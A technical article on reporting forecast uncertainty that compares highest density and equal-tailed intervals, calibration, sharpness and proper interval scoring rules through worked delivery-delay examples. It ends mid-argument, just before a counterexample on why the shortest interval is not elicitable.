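# Highest density intervals and calibrated forecasts: how to report forecast uncertainty to decision-makers

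## What an interval forecast says

A forecast of an uncertain quantity, such as tomorrow's highest temperature or next month's sales, can be a single number or a range with a probability attached. "Between 18 and 23 degrees, with 80% probability" is an interval forecast. Forecasters issue such intervals for weather, electricity demand, inflation, epidemics and stock levels, and people with little training in statistics use them to decide how much to order, build or hold in reserve. Those people need to know whether outcomes fall inside the range as often as the stated probability implies, and whether the range is narrow enough to help them. The forecaster must also choose which range to report, because many ranges hold the same probability. The highest density interval is the shortest of them. The more common equal-tailed interval leaves the same probability below it as above it.

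A point forecast is a single number, with no indication of how accurate it is likely to be. *Prediction Intervals* (Chatfield, 1998) describes a sales manager who asks for one target figure for demand because a range is harder to handle. The manager still has to decide how much stock to make. Too much ties up money in inventory, and too little leaves customers unserved. With a range, the manager can at least prepare for both high and low demand. *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2020) lists several large forecasting exercises whose organisers asked for intervals, directly or by implication, including the M4 and M5 forecasting competitions and the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected epidemic forecasts.

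### From a distribution to an interval

An interval is usually a summary of something larger, the predictive distribution, which gives the forecaster's probabilities for every possible value of the outcome. Suppose that a company is waiting for a delivery and wants to know how many days late it will be. Its forecast is an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 days. Short delays are the most likely, longer ones steadily less so, and there is no upper limit. The probability that the delay is at most *x* days is

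F(x) = 1 − e^(−x/10)

F is the cumulative distribution function. It gives a 63% probability of a delay of 10 days or less and a 5% probability of a delay of more than 30 days.

The density measures how concentrated the probability is around each value. For a delivery delay of x days, it is f(x) = 0.1 × e^(−x/10) per day, which is highest at zero and falls as x increases. The delay has a 9.5% chance of ending within the first day and a 3.5% chance of ending during the eleventh.

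A quantile is the value that the outcome stays at or below with a given probability. Solving F(x) = p for the delivery gives x = −10 × ln(1 − p), so the 90% quantile is 23.0 days and the 50% quantile, or median, is 6.9 days. The median is well below the mean of 10 days because a few very long delays pull the mean up. The chance that a delivery arrives within 10 days is therefore nearly two in three, rather than even.

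The intervals, scores and decisions in later sections are all based on this distribution. It keeps the arithmetic simple, and because it is lopsided, the choice of interval matters. It also implies that if the delivery is already 10 days late, the average further wait is still 10 days, which may not be true of real delays.

The nominal level is the probability that the forecaster assigns to an interval, 80% in the temperature forecast above. The level does not determine where the interval lies. An 80% interval can run from the 5% quantile to the 85% quantile, from the 10% to the 90%, or between any other two quantiles whose levels are 80 percentage points apart. Brehmer and Gneiting point out that this ambiguity affects every continuous distribution, which is why forecasters add a further requirement such as equal tails or minimum length.

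Every interval also has a horizon, the time between making the forecast and the moment it refers to. A forecast made on Monday for Thursday has a horizon of three days. According to Chatfield, errors tend to grow with the horizon for nearly all methods, because the errors of each period accumulate. He also warns against applying the probability of a single interval to several intervals together. A firm that forecasts sales for each of the next twelve months, with a separate 95% interval for each, should expect sales to fall outside at least one interval in far more than one year out of twenty. If misses in different months were independent, the chance of at least one in a year would be 46%.

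### Prediction intervals and intervals for a parameter

Interval forecasts go by several names. Chatfield found "forecast limits", "prediction bounds", "forecast region" and "confidence interval" in the textbooks of the time. He preferred "prediction interval", because statisticians normally keep "confidence interval" for a parameter, which is a fixed but unknown quantity such as the average of a population. A future value, by contrast, is still random when the forecast is made, however much past data there is.

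A confidence interval for an average can be much narrower than the range of possible outcomes. If someone estimates the average roll of a die, which is 3.5, from past rolls, the 95% confidence interval will extend about 0.33 to either side of the estimate after 100 rolls and about 0.03 after 10,000, but the next roll can still be anything from 1 to 6.

*Types of confidence intervals used for prediction*, a help page for the statistical software Minitab, gives an example about the number of calls in a day. The 95% prediction interval for a single day is 230 to 270 calls, and the 95% confidence interval for the average of all days with the same characteristics is 240 to 260. In the standard regression formula, the prediction interval's squared half-width (20² = 400) is the sum of the confidence interval's squared half-width (10² = 100), which reflects uncertainty about the average, and 300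 for the variation of individual days around that average. With unlimited data, the 100 would vanish and the confidence interval would shrink to a point. The prediction interval would still run from roughly 233 to 267 because the 300 would remain.

For a lopsided quantity, the gap can be much larger. Suppose the company in the delivery example had estimated its mean delay of 10 days from 100 past deliveries. The 95% confidence interval for the mean would then run from about 8.3 to 12.3 days, but only about 14% of individual delays would fall in that range. A manager who mistook the confidence interval for a forecast would expect one delivery in twenty to fall outside it, when about six in seven would.

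A credible interval is the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval. Bayesian statisticians describe their uncertainty about a parameter with probabilities, so a 95% credible interval contains the parameter with 95% probability, given the data and the analyst's prior assumptions. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that, over many repeated samples, produces intervals containing the true parameter 95% of the time. For the mean delay, a conventional "uninformative" prior assumption gives the same interval, 8.3 to 12.3 days. The manager's mistake would be just as large with a credible interval, because it also describes the mean and leaves out the variation between single deliveries.

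Engineers also use tolerance intervals. Luko and Brown, writing for the standards organisation ASTM, define a tolerance interval as one that captures a specified proportion of a population, such as 99% of the parts from a production line. They advise choosing the type of interval by its purpose, with a confidence interval for an unknown parameter and a prediction interval for one or more future observations.

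Software documentation does not always distinguish prediction intervals from confidence intervals. Minitab puts its prediction interval under a title about confidence intervals. The SAS documentation page *Forecasting Step* calls the limits around its forecasts "confidence limits" and gives them the textbook definition for a parameter. The blog post *prediction interval confidence interval* (2014), written for people who forecast electricity demand, attributes the confusion to statisticians and economists following different standards.

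Even trained professionals can misjudge results when they confuse the precision of an estimate with the variation in individual outcomes. In *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, Zhang, Heck and colleagues ran three preregistered, randomised experiments with medical professionals, professional data scientists and tenure-track faculty. Participants saw the same scientific findings displayed with only the precision of the estimate, only the variation in individual outcomes, or both. Those who saw only the precision could substantially overestimate a treatment's effect, while those who saw both judged it more accurately. The findings concerned treatments rather than forecasts, but the delivery manager would make the same error.

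### Calibration and sharpness

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their intervals. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, measured it for two-hour-ahead forecasts of wind speed at a wind energy centre on the border of Oregon and Washington. The simplest of their three forecasting methods centred each forecast on the latest measured speed and used its 19 most recent errors to set the spread. Over 5,136 forecasts from May to November 2003, its 90% intervals contained 89.2% of the outcomes.

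Calibration is the same idea applied to all of a forecaster's probabilities. *Verifying probabilistic forecasts* (Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, 2004) defines a method as calibrated if events with a stated probability *p* occur with relative frequency *p*. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on 100 days, it should rain on about 30 of them. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that work on conformal prediction, a family of methods that set interval width from past errors, uses "calibration" more narrowly, to mean only a guarantee about average coverage.

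Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are. An 80% interval of 18 to 23 degrees is sharper than one of 12 to 29. *A Measure of Predictive Sharpness for Probabilistic Models* (2025) emphasises that sharpness is a property of the forecast alone, so forecasters can measure it before they know the outcome. They usually measure it by average interval width. Some researchers use entropy, a measure of how spread out a whole distribution is, but the same paper finds that entropy can rank two distributions in the wrong order when they concentrate their probability in different ways.

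*Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022), a guide to forecast-scoring software, explains why forecasts are judged by these two properties and not simply by how close they come to the truth. The ideal predictive distribution would equal the distribution that generates the outcome, but nobody ever sees that distribution. Forecasters see one outcome at a time, so they check whether the outcomes are consistent with the forecasts and how concentrated the forecasts were. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery proposed making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration, and most of the field has since adopted that aim.

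Their simulation shows why calibration alone is not enough. In each of 10,000 rounds, a computer drew a number μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. This number represents everything a forecaster could know about the day's weather. The computer then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster knew μ and issued that second distribution as the forecast. A "climatological" forecaster ignored μ and always issued the long-run distribution of outcomes, which is normal with mean 0 and variance 2. The ideal forecaster's 90% intervals contained 90.0% of the outcomes and the climatological forecaster's contained 90.7%, but the climatological forecaster's intervals were 41% wider (4.65 compared with 3.29).

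Besides being wider, the climatological interval is the same every day, from about −2.3 to 2.3. It contains the outcome with 98% probability on a day when μ is 0, but with only 63% probability when μ is 2. Its coverage is 90% on average over all days, but a user cannot learn from it whether today is unusual. Two other forecasters in the simulation used deliberately distorted versions of μ, and their 90% intervals also contained the outcome about 90% of the time (90.1% and 89.5%).

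Anyone can produce a sharp but uncalibrated forecast by reporting a narrower range. Halving the ideal forecaster's interval gives a width of 1.65, much narrower than the ideal or climatological interval, but it contains only 59% of the outcomes. A user who expected a miss one time in ten would see one about four times in ten. The interval score adds an interval's width to a penalty for any miss, so lower scores are better. The ideal forecaster averages about 4.1, the climatological one 5.8 and the halved interval 6.3, the worst of the three. Cutting the ideal interval by only 30% leaves a coverage of 75% and a score of about 4.8, which is still better than the 5.8 from ignoring the day's information. But the stated 90% coverage would still be false, and a user who relied on it to set a reserve would set the reserve too low.

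Putting calibration first raises a theoretical difficulty, because a calibrated forecaster might still be sharper than the ideal one. Gneiting and colleagues conjectured that a sufficiently calibrated forecaster's distributions are always at least as spread out as the ideal forecaster's, but they also constructed examples in which forecasters with weaker kinds of calibration are sharper. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) identified the kind of calibration that the argument needs, called autocalibration, which means that across all the occasions on which a forecaster issues a given distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution. For autocalibrated forecasters, minimising the expected penalty for error is the same as maximising sharpness. The climatological forecaster issues the same distribution every day, and it is autocalibrated because that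 distribution matches the outcomes across all days. It is worse than the ideal forecaster only because it is less sharp.

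## How highest density and equal-tailed intervals differ

An 80% interval leaves out 20% of the probability. The equal-tailed interval splits that 20% evenly between the two ends, while the highest density interval (HDI) splits it in whatever way makes the interval shortest.

In symbols, let 1 − α be the nominal level, so that α is 0.2 for an 80% interval, and let Q(p) be the quantile for probability p. The equal-tailed interval runs from Q(α/2) to Q(1 − α/2). To find the HDI, O'Neill (2022), in *Computing highest density regions for continuous univariate distributions with known probability functions*, varies θ, the probability below the interval's lower end. The interval then runs from Q(θ) to Q(θ + 1 − α), and its length is

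W(θ) = Q(θ + 1 − α) − Q(θ), where 0 ≤ θ ≤ α

The equal-tailed interval sets θ to α/2. The HDI uses the θ that makes W(θ) smallest.

The delivery forecast is an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 days. An 80% interval with probability θ below its lower end has a length of 10 × ln((1 − θ)/(0.2 − θ)) days. The length is 16.1 days when θ is 0, 18.5 when it is 0.05, 22.0 when it is 0.10 and 28.3 when it is 0.15. The HDI is the shortest 80% interval, so it runs from zero to the 80% quantile, 16.1 days. The equal-tailed interval has θ = 0.10 and runs from 1.1 to 23.0 days.

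Both intervals include the range from 1.1 to 16.1 days, which holds 70% of the probability. The HDI also includes the first 1.1 days, where the density is highest, and these hold another 10%. The equal-tailed interval instead includes the 6.9 days from 16.1 to 23.0, which hold the same 10%. The HDI is therefore 27% shorter, but the chance of a delay beyond its upper end is 20% rather than 10%, which matters to anyone who treats that end as a safe limit.

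When a distribution peaks in the middle, as many do, the HDI has the same density at both ends. If the density were higher at the lower end, the forecaster could shorten the interval by extending it slightly there and trimming the same probability from the upper end. In the delivery example, the density is 0.1 per day at zero and 0.02 at 16.1 days, but the forecaster cannot extend the interval below zero because delays cannot be negative.

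When a distribution is slightly lopsided, the HDI is only a little shorter than the equal-tailed interval. For example, a chi-squared distribution with 30 degrees of freedom has one peak and a somewhat longer upper tail. O'Neill computes its 98% HDI as 13.9 to 49.3. The equal-tailed interval is 15.0 to 50.9, about 1.5% longer. Brehmer and Gneiting note that the two intervals are identical for a symmetric density with a single peak, such as the normal distribution.

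A highest density region need not be a single interval. It is the set of all outcomes whose density reaches a cutoff f*:

R = {x : f(x) ≥ f*}

The cutoff is the highest one for which the set still holds at least 1 − α of the probability. O'Neill proves that no other set with the same probability is smaller. Any other set would have to replace some values above the cutoff with values below it, and it would need a longer stretch of these lower-density values to make up the same probability. When the density has one peak, the set is a single interval, the HDI.

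### Computing them from simulated outcomes

Many forecasting models produce simulated outcomes, or draws, rather than a formula for the quantiles, so the forecaster has to estimate the interval from the draws. The most direct way to estimate an HDI is to sort the draws and slide a window along them, as Liu, Gelman and Zheng (2013) describe in *Simulation-efficient shortest probability intervals*. They developed their work for Bayesian parameter estimates, but the calculation is the same for draws of a future outcome.

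Suppose a forecaster simulates ten delivery delays and sorts them: 0.5, 1.6, 2.9, 4.3, 6.0, 8.0, 10.5, 13.9, 19.0 and 30.0 days. An 80% interval must contain eight of the ten, which leaves three possible windows of consecutive draws. The window from the first draw to the eighth is 13.4 days long, the second to the ninth is 17.4, and the third to the tenth is 27.1. The estimated HDI is the shortest of these, 0.5 to 13.9 days. The equal-tailed estimate drops one draw from each end and gives 1.6 to 19.0 days. With 1,000 draws, the forecaster would compare 201 windows of 800 draws each.

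The estimated HDI in this small example is shorter than the true one, and Liu and colleagues found that this is a general tendency. They drew 500 values from a known distribution, computed 95% intervals from them and repeated this 20,000 times. For both a normal and a skewed gamma distribution, the shortest window had the lowest coverage of all the methods they compared, because it tends to fall where the draws lie close together by chance.

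The position of the shortest window is also noisy. The length W(θ) hardly changes with θ near its minimum, so windows in different places can be almost equally short. In the chi-squared example, the two intervals differ by more than one unit at each end but by only 1.5% in length. With a few hundred draws, sampling noise can easily determine which of many windows of similar length is the shortest.

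Liu and colleagues reduce this noise with a method called Spin. It replaces each end of the shortest window with a weighted average of the neighbouring draws, using weights that minimise the expected squared error. It then repeats the calculation on 50 random resamples of the draws and averages the weights. In their normal example, Spin with 300 draws gave a better interval than the shortest window with 500. They concede that doubling the number of draws may be simpler when simulation is fast, but a complicated model can take hours or days to produce the equivalent of a few hundred independent draws.

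A window cannot extend past the smallest draw, which is why the estimate above starts at 0.5 days rather than zero. Liu and colleagues add an artificial draw at the boundary when its location is known. An HDI that starts at a known boundary can be less noisy than an equal-tailed interval, because its upper end lies where draws are more plentiful. With 500 simulated delays, the standard error is about 0.9 days for the 80% quantile, where an 80% HDI starting at the boundary ends, and about 1.3 days for the 90% quantile, where the 80% equal-tailed interval ends.

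The sliding window always returns one interval, so it cannot find a region made of several pieces. The usual method for regions comes from Hyndman's *Computing and Graphing Highest Density Regions* (1996) and works with the heights of the density:

1. Calculate the density at each draw.
2. Sort these density values. For an 80% region, the cutoff f* is the value with one fifth of them below it.
3. Search a fine grid of possible outcomes and keep those whose density is at least f*.

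Four fifths of the draws have a density above the cutoff, so the region holds 80% of the probability. In the delivery example, the density values at the draws are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, so the cutoff is 0.02. The density falls to 0.02 at 16.1 days, the upper end of the HDI.

### How much to smooth

The density quantile method needs a density, and a forecaster who has only draws must estimate it first. *Nonparametric estimation of directional highest density regions* (2020) identifies this estimate as the weak point. More draws can make the cutoff as accurate as needed if the density is known, but if it is unknown, a reasonable estimate may be impossible in areas with few draws. *Bandwidth selection for kernel density estimators of multivariate level sets* (2018) points out that the cutoff itself depends on the estimated density, which makes the problem harder than finding where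 a density exceeds a fixed height.

The most common estimate places a small bump over each draw and adds them up. The width of the bumps, or bandwidth, determines how smooth the result is. With narrow bumps, random clusters of draws look like separate peaks, and the region can break into pieces that do not exist in the true distribution. Wide bumps can merge two real peaks into one.

The bandwidth that best estimates the whole density may not be the best one for estimating the region. Samworth and Wand (2010), in *Asymptotics and optimal bandwidth selection for highest density region estimation*, illustrate this with a density that has a narrow spike on top of a broad hump. Reproducing the spike requires narrow bumps, but the region depends on where the density crosses the cutoff, not on the spike's exact shape, so a considerably wider bump finds the region better. They therefore choose the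 bandwidth that minimises the probability that an outcome falls inside either the estimated or the true region but not both. Under their conditions, the best bandwidth is inversely proportional to the fifth root of the number of draws, so halving it requires 32 times as many draws.

The software package hdrcde, which Hyndman, Einbeck and Wand (2026) document in *Highest Density Regions and Conditional Density Estimation*, uses this rule by default. For quantities such as delays, where bumps near zero can extend below zero, users can estimate the density on a transformed scale, such as the logarithm, so that negative outcomes get no probability.

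Software can still get the highest density region badly wrong when a distribution has an unusual shape. O'Neill compared four packages, including his own, and found them all reasonably accurate for distributions with one peak. He then tried a distribution with peaks at both ends of its range, where the correct region has two pieces. The version of hdrcde he tested returned 18 pieces, and another package, HDInterval, returned three. On a more extreme version of the distribution, hdrcde returned roughly the opposite of the correct region, so a region meant to hold 90% of the probability held about 10%. More simulated values would have improved the results, but a user who did not know the true shape would have had no warning that they were wrong. O'Neill's own package avoided these errors because it uses the known shape of each distribution, which also limits it to standard families of distributions.

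### Changing the scale of measurement

The HDI depends on the scale used to measure the outcome. Converting days to hours stretches every part of the range equally, so the delivery HDI becomes 0 to 386 hours and still covers the same delays. A logarithmic scale stretches some parts more than others. The step from 1 to 2 days is as long there as the step from 10 to 20, because both double the delay. An interval that is short in days may therefore be long on the logarithmic scale.

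If the delay is x days and has density f(x), its natural logarithm has density x × f(x). In the delivery example, f(x) is highest at zero, but x × f(x) is highest at 10 days. The 80% HDI of the logarithm must have equal densities at its ends, a and b, which gives two equations:

a × e^(−a/10) = b × e^(−b/10)

e^(−a/10) − e^(−b/10) = 0.8

The solution, converted back to days, is 1.7 to 30.8.

| 80% interval for the delivery delay | Range in days | Length in days | Probability below | Probability above |
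|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-tailed | 1.1 to 23.0 | 22.0 | 10% | 10% |
| HDI of the delay | 0 to 16.1 | 16.1 | 0% | 20% |
| HDI of the logarithm, converted back | 1.7 to 30.8 | 29.1 | 15% | 5% |

All three intervals describe the same forecast. The HDI of the logarithm is the longest in days, but its upper end is only 18 times its lower end, compared with 22 times for the equal-tailed interval. For the HDI in days, this ratio is infinite because the interval starts at zero. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on scale as a concern about HDIs and restrict their recommendation to quantities on an understandable scale.

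Taking logarithms does not change which delays the equal-tailed interval covers. The delays stay in the same order, so 10% of the probability is still below the logarithm of 1.1 days and 10% is still above the logarithm of 23.0 days. This holds for any transformation that preserves the order of the outcomes.

Scale matters because forecasters often model the logarithm of quantities that cannot be negative, such as sales or case numbers. If their software computes the HDI before converting back, the interval will not be the shortest one in the units users work with. In the delivery example, that interval would be almost twice as long as the HDI computed in days. A forecaster who reports an HDI should therefore say on which scale it is shortest.

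### Forecasts with two peaks

Some forecasts have two separate groups of likely outcomes. Suppose there is a 40% chance that customs officers inspect the shipment. If they don't, the delay is normally distributed with a mean of 5 days and a standard deviation of 1 day. If they do, it is normally distributed with a mean of 25 days and a standard deviation of 2 days.

The 80% equal-tailed interval is 4.0 to 26.3 days. About half of its length, from 8 to 19 days, covers delays with a combined probability of only 0.14%. The shortest single interval, 3.5 to 25.5 days, is only 0.3 days shorter, because neither group of delays contains 80% of the probability on its own. The highest density region has two pieces, 3.3 to 6.7 days and 23.2 to 26.8 days. Their total length is 7.0 days, less than a third of the length of either interval. The user can also see from the region that the delivery will probably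 be either about 5 or about 25 days late.

An interval centred on the mean also works badly here. The mean delay is 13 days, but a 13-day delay almost never occurs, and an 80% interval centred on the mean would run from 1 to 25 days. Rob Hyndman raised this objection in *Highest-density forecast regions for nonlinear and non-normal time series models* (1995). Forecasters usually reported intervals symmetric about the mean, although many newer models produced forecasts that were lopsided or had several peaks. He proposed highest density regions for those cases.

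In *Visualization of probabilistic forecasts* (R-bloggers, 2014), Hyndman forecast a blowfly population from A. J. Nicholson's data. He used a threshold model, which follows different equations depending on whether an earlier value was above or below a set level. He simulated thousands of possible futures and computed a separate region for each future date. The forecast distributions had one peak for the first ten steps ahead and two after that, when the 50% region split into two pieces. When he applied the same procedure to monthly US housing sales, every forecast distribution had one peak and every region was a single interval.

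Conformal methods can also produce regions made of separate pieces. *Highest Probability Density Conformal Regions* (2024) describes a method that finds the smallest set with the required probability under an estimated density and records the quantile levels where each piece begins and ends. It then uses past errors at those levels to position the pieces.

A highest density region with a low nominal level can leave out an important group of outcomes. In the customs example, the 50% region is 3.6 to 6.4 days. It excludes the later group because every delay in that group has a lower probability density than the delays near 5 days. A user who saw only this region might not suspect a 40% chance of waiting more than three weeks. Hyndman's blowfly graph shows the 50% and 95% regions together, which makes such an omission less likely.

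The length of a region is also an incomplete measure of uncertainty. In *On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions*, Goring, Paoletti and colleagues (2026) propose measuring uncertainty by this length, arguing that variance can overstate it when a distribution has several peaks or a long tail. In the customs example, the standard deviation is 9.9 days, even though the delay is fairly predictable once the company knows whether there is an inspection. But if an inspection led to a delay of about 50 days instead of 25, the total length of the region would still be 7.0 days. The length measures the spread within each group of likely delays but not the distance between the groups, which would matter to a company that pays for every day of waiting.

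### Counts

When the outcome is a count, such as the number of machines that break down in a week, there may be no interval with exactly the probability the forecaster asks for. Suppose breakdowns follow a Poisson distribution, a common model for counts, with an average of one a week. The probabilities of zero, one and two breakdowns are 37%, 37% and 18%, so the interval from 0 to 1 holds 74% of the probability and the interval from 0 to 2 holds 92%. The shortest interval that holds at least 80% is therefore 0 to 2, and outcomes will fall inside it 92% of the time even if the forecast is perfect. For this reason, O'Neill distinguishes the minimum probability the forecaster asks for from the actual probability the region contains.

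Equal-tailed intervals for counts may not be unique. Brehmer and Gneiting give the example of an outcome that is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities of 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%. Any value from 0 to 1 is a 10% quantile, and any value from 2 to 3 is a 90% quantile. If the ends must be whole numbers, four intervals qualify as 80% equal-tailed intervals: 1 to 2, 0 to 2, 1 to 3 and 0 to 3. Their probabilities range from 80% to 100%. The 80% HDI is 1 to 2, which has a probability of exactly 80%.

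When zero is very likely, the HDI can shrink to a single number. Suppose a shop has an 85% chance of receiving no orders for a spare part next week, a 12% chance of one order and a 3% chance of two. The 80% HDI contains only zero, while the 80% equal-tailed interval is 0 to 1. A stock manager who saw only the HDI would not see the possible orders, which are the reason for stocking the part.

A rainfall forecast can give exactly zero rain its own probability and spread the rest over a continuous range of amounts. O'Neill explains that in such mixtures, the highest density region includes single values with their own probability first, because they add probability without adding length. If there is a 50% chance of a dry day, the 80% region consists of zero and the amounts with the highest probability density that together hold another 30%.

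For counts and mixtures, the forecaster can avoid confusion by reporting the interval's actual probability, such as "0 to 2 breakdowns, with 92% probability." Labeling that interval "80%" would make a well-calibrated forecast look too cautious.

### The case for each kind

The argument for the HDI is strongest when the most likely outcomes lie at the edge of the possible range. The equal-tailed delivery interval excludes delays of less than 1.1 days, although the density is highest there. Liu and colleagues "strongly prefer" the shortest interval in such cases. Their example is an analysis of experiments in eight schools, which estimated how much a treatment's effect varied between schools. The most probable amount of variation was zero, yet the equal-tailed interval left out the values closest to zero. But in another of their examples, a study of social networks with highly skewed estimates,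 the two kinds of interval did not differ much. They also suggest that equal-tailed intervals became standard partly because they are easy to compute from simulations, and note that HDIs were the norm before simulation became common.

Brehmer and Gneiting prefer equal-tailed intervals. Their endpoints are quantiles, whose meaning does not depend on the shape of the distribution or the scale of measurement. Equal-tailed intervals are also elicitable, meaning a scoring rule can reward forecasters for reporting them truthfully, and no such rule exists for highest density intervals in general.

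The main advantage of an equal-tailed interval, for a user who does not see the whole distribution, is that the probability in each tail is known. Given an 80% equal-tailed interval of 1.1 to 23.0 days, the user knows that there is a 10% chance of waiting longer than 23.0 days. With an 80% HDI, the chance of exceeding the upper limit could be anything up to 20%. For the HDI of 0 to 16.1 days it is the full 20%, because a delay cannot be less than zero, but in the chi-squared example both tails contain probability and the user could not work out how the excluded probability divides between them.

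For a roughly symmetric forecast with one peak, the equal-tailed interval is almost as short as the HDI and is the simpler choice. For a lopsided forecast, an HDI is useful to someone who wants the most likely outcomes in the smallest range, provided the forecaster states the probability beyond each end. When the outcomes form two distinct groups, neither interval describes the forecast well, and the forecaster should report separate ranges with the probability of each. In the customs example, the forecaster would report a 55% chance of a delay of 3.3 to 6.7 days and a 25% chance of one of 23.2 to 26.8 days.

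## How interval forecasts are scored

Forecasters who are ranked by a score have a reason to report whatever gives them the best expected score. If that differs from what they believe, users receive distorted forecasts, and the ranking favours the people who distort them most skilfully. Statisticians therefore look for proper scoring rules, under which forecasters cannot improve their expected score by reporting something other than what they believe. A rule is strictly proper if any other report would make their expected score worse.

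Improper rules can look sensible. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, describe one that the FluSight influenza forecasting challenge used until its 2018/2019 edition. It added up the probabilities a forecaster gave to the observed outcome and nearby ones, so near misses earned credit. Suppose an epidemic is equally likely to peak in week 1, 2 or 3, and the rule allows an error of one week. A forecaster who claims to be certain of week 2 always gets a perfect score, while one who honestly reports a third for each week gets a worse score if the peak comes in week 1 or 3.

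### The interval score

The usual score for intervals comes from the statistician Robert Winkler, who published it in 1972. For an interval from l to u with nominal level 1 − α, and an outcome y, it is

S = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from y to the nearer end, if y lies outside the interval)

Lower scores are better, and the penalty for a miss grows in proportion to its distance from the interval. For an 80% interval, α is 0.2 and each day of distance adds 10 points. For a 95% interval, each day adds 40 points because misses should be rarer. *FinBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial forecasts by AI agents, applies the same formula to 80% intervals for investment returns.

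The factor 2/α determines which interval has the best expected score. Extending the upper end of an 80% interval by an hour always adds one hour to the score through the extra width, but reduces the penalty by ten hours if the outcome lies beyond the new end. The extension therefore improves the expected score as long as the chance of exceeding the upper end is more than 10%, so the best upper end is the 90% quantile. By the same reasoning, the best lower end is the 10% quantile, which makes the equal-tailed interval the best report.

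If misses above and below the interval carry different penalties, the best ends move to other quantiles. For example, if the penalty for misses above the interval is 5 per day instead of 10, the best upper end is the 80% quantile. An organiser can therefore obtain honest reports of the interval between any two quantiles, provided that everyone knows in advance which two.

The equal-tailed interval is also the best report under some other scores. Allen, Burnello and Ziegel (2025), in *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts*, note that an organiser can transform the outcome and both ends of the interval, for example by taking logarithms, before applying Winkler's formula. This changes the penalty for each miss but not which interval is best. Brehmer and Gneiting proved that Winkler's score is essentially the only choice if the score must treat misses above and below the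 interval alike and stay the same when the same amount is added to the outcome and both ends.

### The delivery forecast

The two 80% intervals for the delivery delay get these scores:

| Actual delay | Equal-tailed interval, 1.1 to 23.0 days | HDI, 0 to 16.1 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 days | 27.5 | 16.1 |
| 10 days | 22.0 | 16.1 |
| 20 days | 22.0 | 55.2 |
| 30 days | 91.7 | 155.2 |
| Expected score | 32.5 | 36.1 |

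The expected scores follow from the average further wait, which is always 10 days, however late the delivery already is. The equal-tailed interval is 22.0 wide. Delays beyond its upper end add 0.1 × 10 × 10 = 10.0 on average, and delays below its lower end add 0.5. The HDI is 16.1 wide, and delays beyond its upper end add 0.2 × 10 × 10 = 20.0 on average.

The HDI scores better when the delay is under 16.7 days, which happens 81% of the time. It still scores worse on average because it misses more often and its misses incur larger penalties. A forecaster who reports the HDI should expect a score 11% higher, and therefore worse, than one who holds the same belief but reports the equal-tailed interval. If an organiser asks for the shortest interval but ranks forecasters by this score, forecasters will do better by reporting the equal-tailed interval instead.

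For counts, the shorter of two valid equal-tailed intervals has no better expected score than the longer one. In Brehmer and Gneiting's example of a count from 0 to 3, the interval from 1 to 2 has a width of 1 and an expected penalty of 2, while the interval from 0 to 3 has a width of 3 and no penalty, so both have an expected score of 3.

### Separating miscalibration from lack of information

A single average score does not reveal why a forecaster did badly. Allen and colleagues split the expected interval score into three parts:

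expected score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration

Uncertainty is the score a forecaster would get by always issuing the long-run equal-tailed interval. Discrimination is how much the information in the forecasts could improve that score. Miscalibration is how much worse the score is because the interval's ends are not at the right quantiles given that information.

In the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, the climatological forecaster has no miscalibration and no discrimination, so recalibration would not help. Halving the width of the ideal interval gave a score of 6.3. A user could double the width again to recover the ideal score of 4.1, so about a third of the 6.3 is miscalibration that recalibration would remove.

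With real data, nobody knows the right quantiles for each interval, so Allen and colleagues estimate them from past outcomes. They assume that outcomes tend to be higher when the ends of the interval are higher. Their method can detect errors that cancel out in a simple count of how many outcomes fell inside their intervals.

### The search for a score that favours the shortest interval

In *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts*, Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues (2018) asked how to compare forecasters when nobody has specified the quantiles. A researcher has the outcomes and two long series of intervals with the same nominal level. One forecaster may have reported equal-tailed intervals and the other HDIs.

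If both series have the right coverage, the researcher can choose the one with the shorter average width. Usually at least one misses its nominal level, and the researcher then needs to decide how much extra width is acceptable for better coverage. Askanazi and colleagues wanted a score that sets this trade-off and under which the shortest well-calibrated interval is the best report. They also required that the researcher could compute it without knowing the true distribution or the quantiles the forecasters had in mind.

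Winkler's score did not meet these conditions. In one example, the outcome lies between 0 and 1, and small values are the most likely. The shortest 75% interval was 0.13 wide and had the correct coverage. A competing interval was 0.19 wide and contained the outcome only 70% of the time, yet it had a better (lower) expected score, 0.26 against 0.29, because its ends were closer to the 12.5% and 87.5% quantiles.

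An alternative is to add a fixed penalty for any miss, whatever its distance. For the delivery forecast, with a penalty of 50 days, the interval with the lowest expected score is the 80% HDI, 0 to 16.1 days. But this penalty leads to the 80% HDI only when the mean delay is 10 days. If the mean were 20 days, the best report would be 0 to 18.3 days, which holds 60% of the probability, while the 80% HDI would be 0 to 32.2 days. If the mean were 50 days or more, the best report would be the single value zero, because widening the interval would add more to the score than it would save in expected penalties. A very uncertain forecaster would therefore get the best expected score by reporting no uncertainty.

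This is a version of what Askanazi and colleagues call Casella's paradox, after the statistician George Casella. Setting the right penalty requires knowing the distribution, which the forecaster is supposed to supply. After several such failures, they concluded the problem was "perhaps unsolvable".

### Why no such score exists

Brehmer and Gneiting showed that the shortest interval with a given coverage is not elicitable for many practically relevant classes of distributions. A feature of a distribution is elicitable, relative to a class of distributions, if one scoring rule makes its true value the unique best report for every distribution in the class. The mean is elicitable because squared error has the lowest expected value at the mean, and the median is elicitable through absolute error. Equal-tailed intervals are elicitable because their ends are quantiles. When a quantile is not unique,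 as with some counts, every valid value is equally good.

Their simplest counterexample for the shortest interval, which they take from earlier work by Frongillo and Kash, needs only two distributions. At a nominal level of 80%, they can be described as forecasts of a delay:

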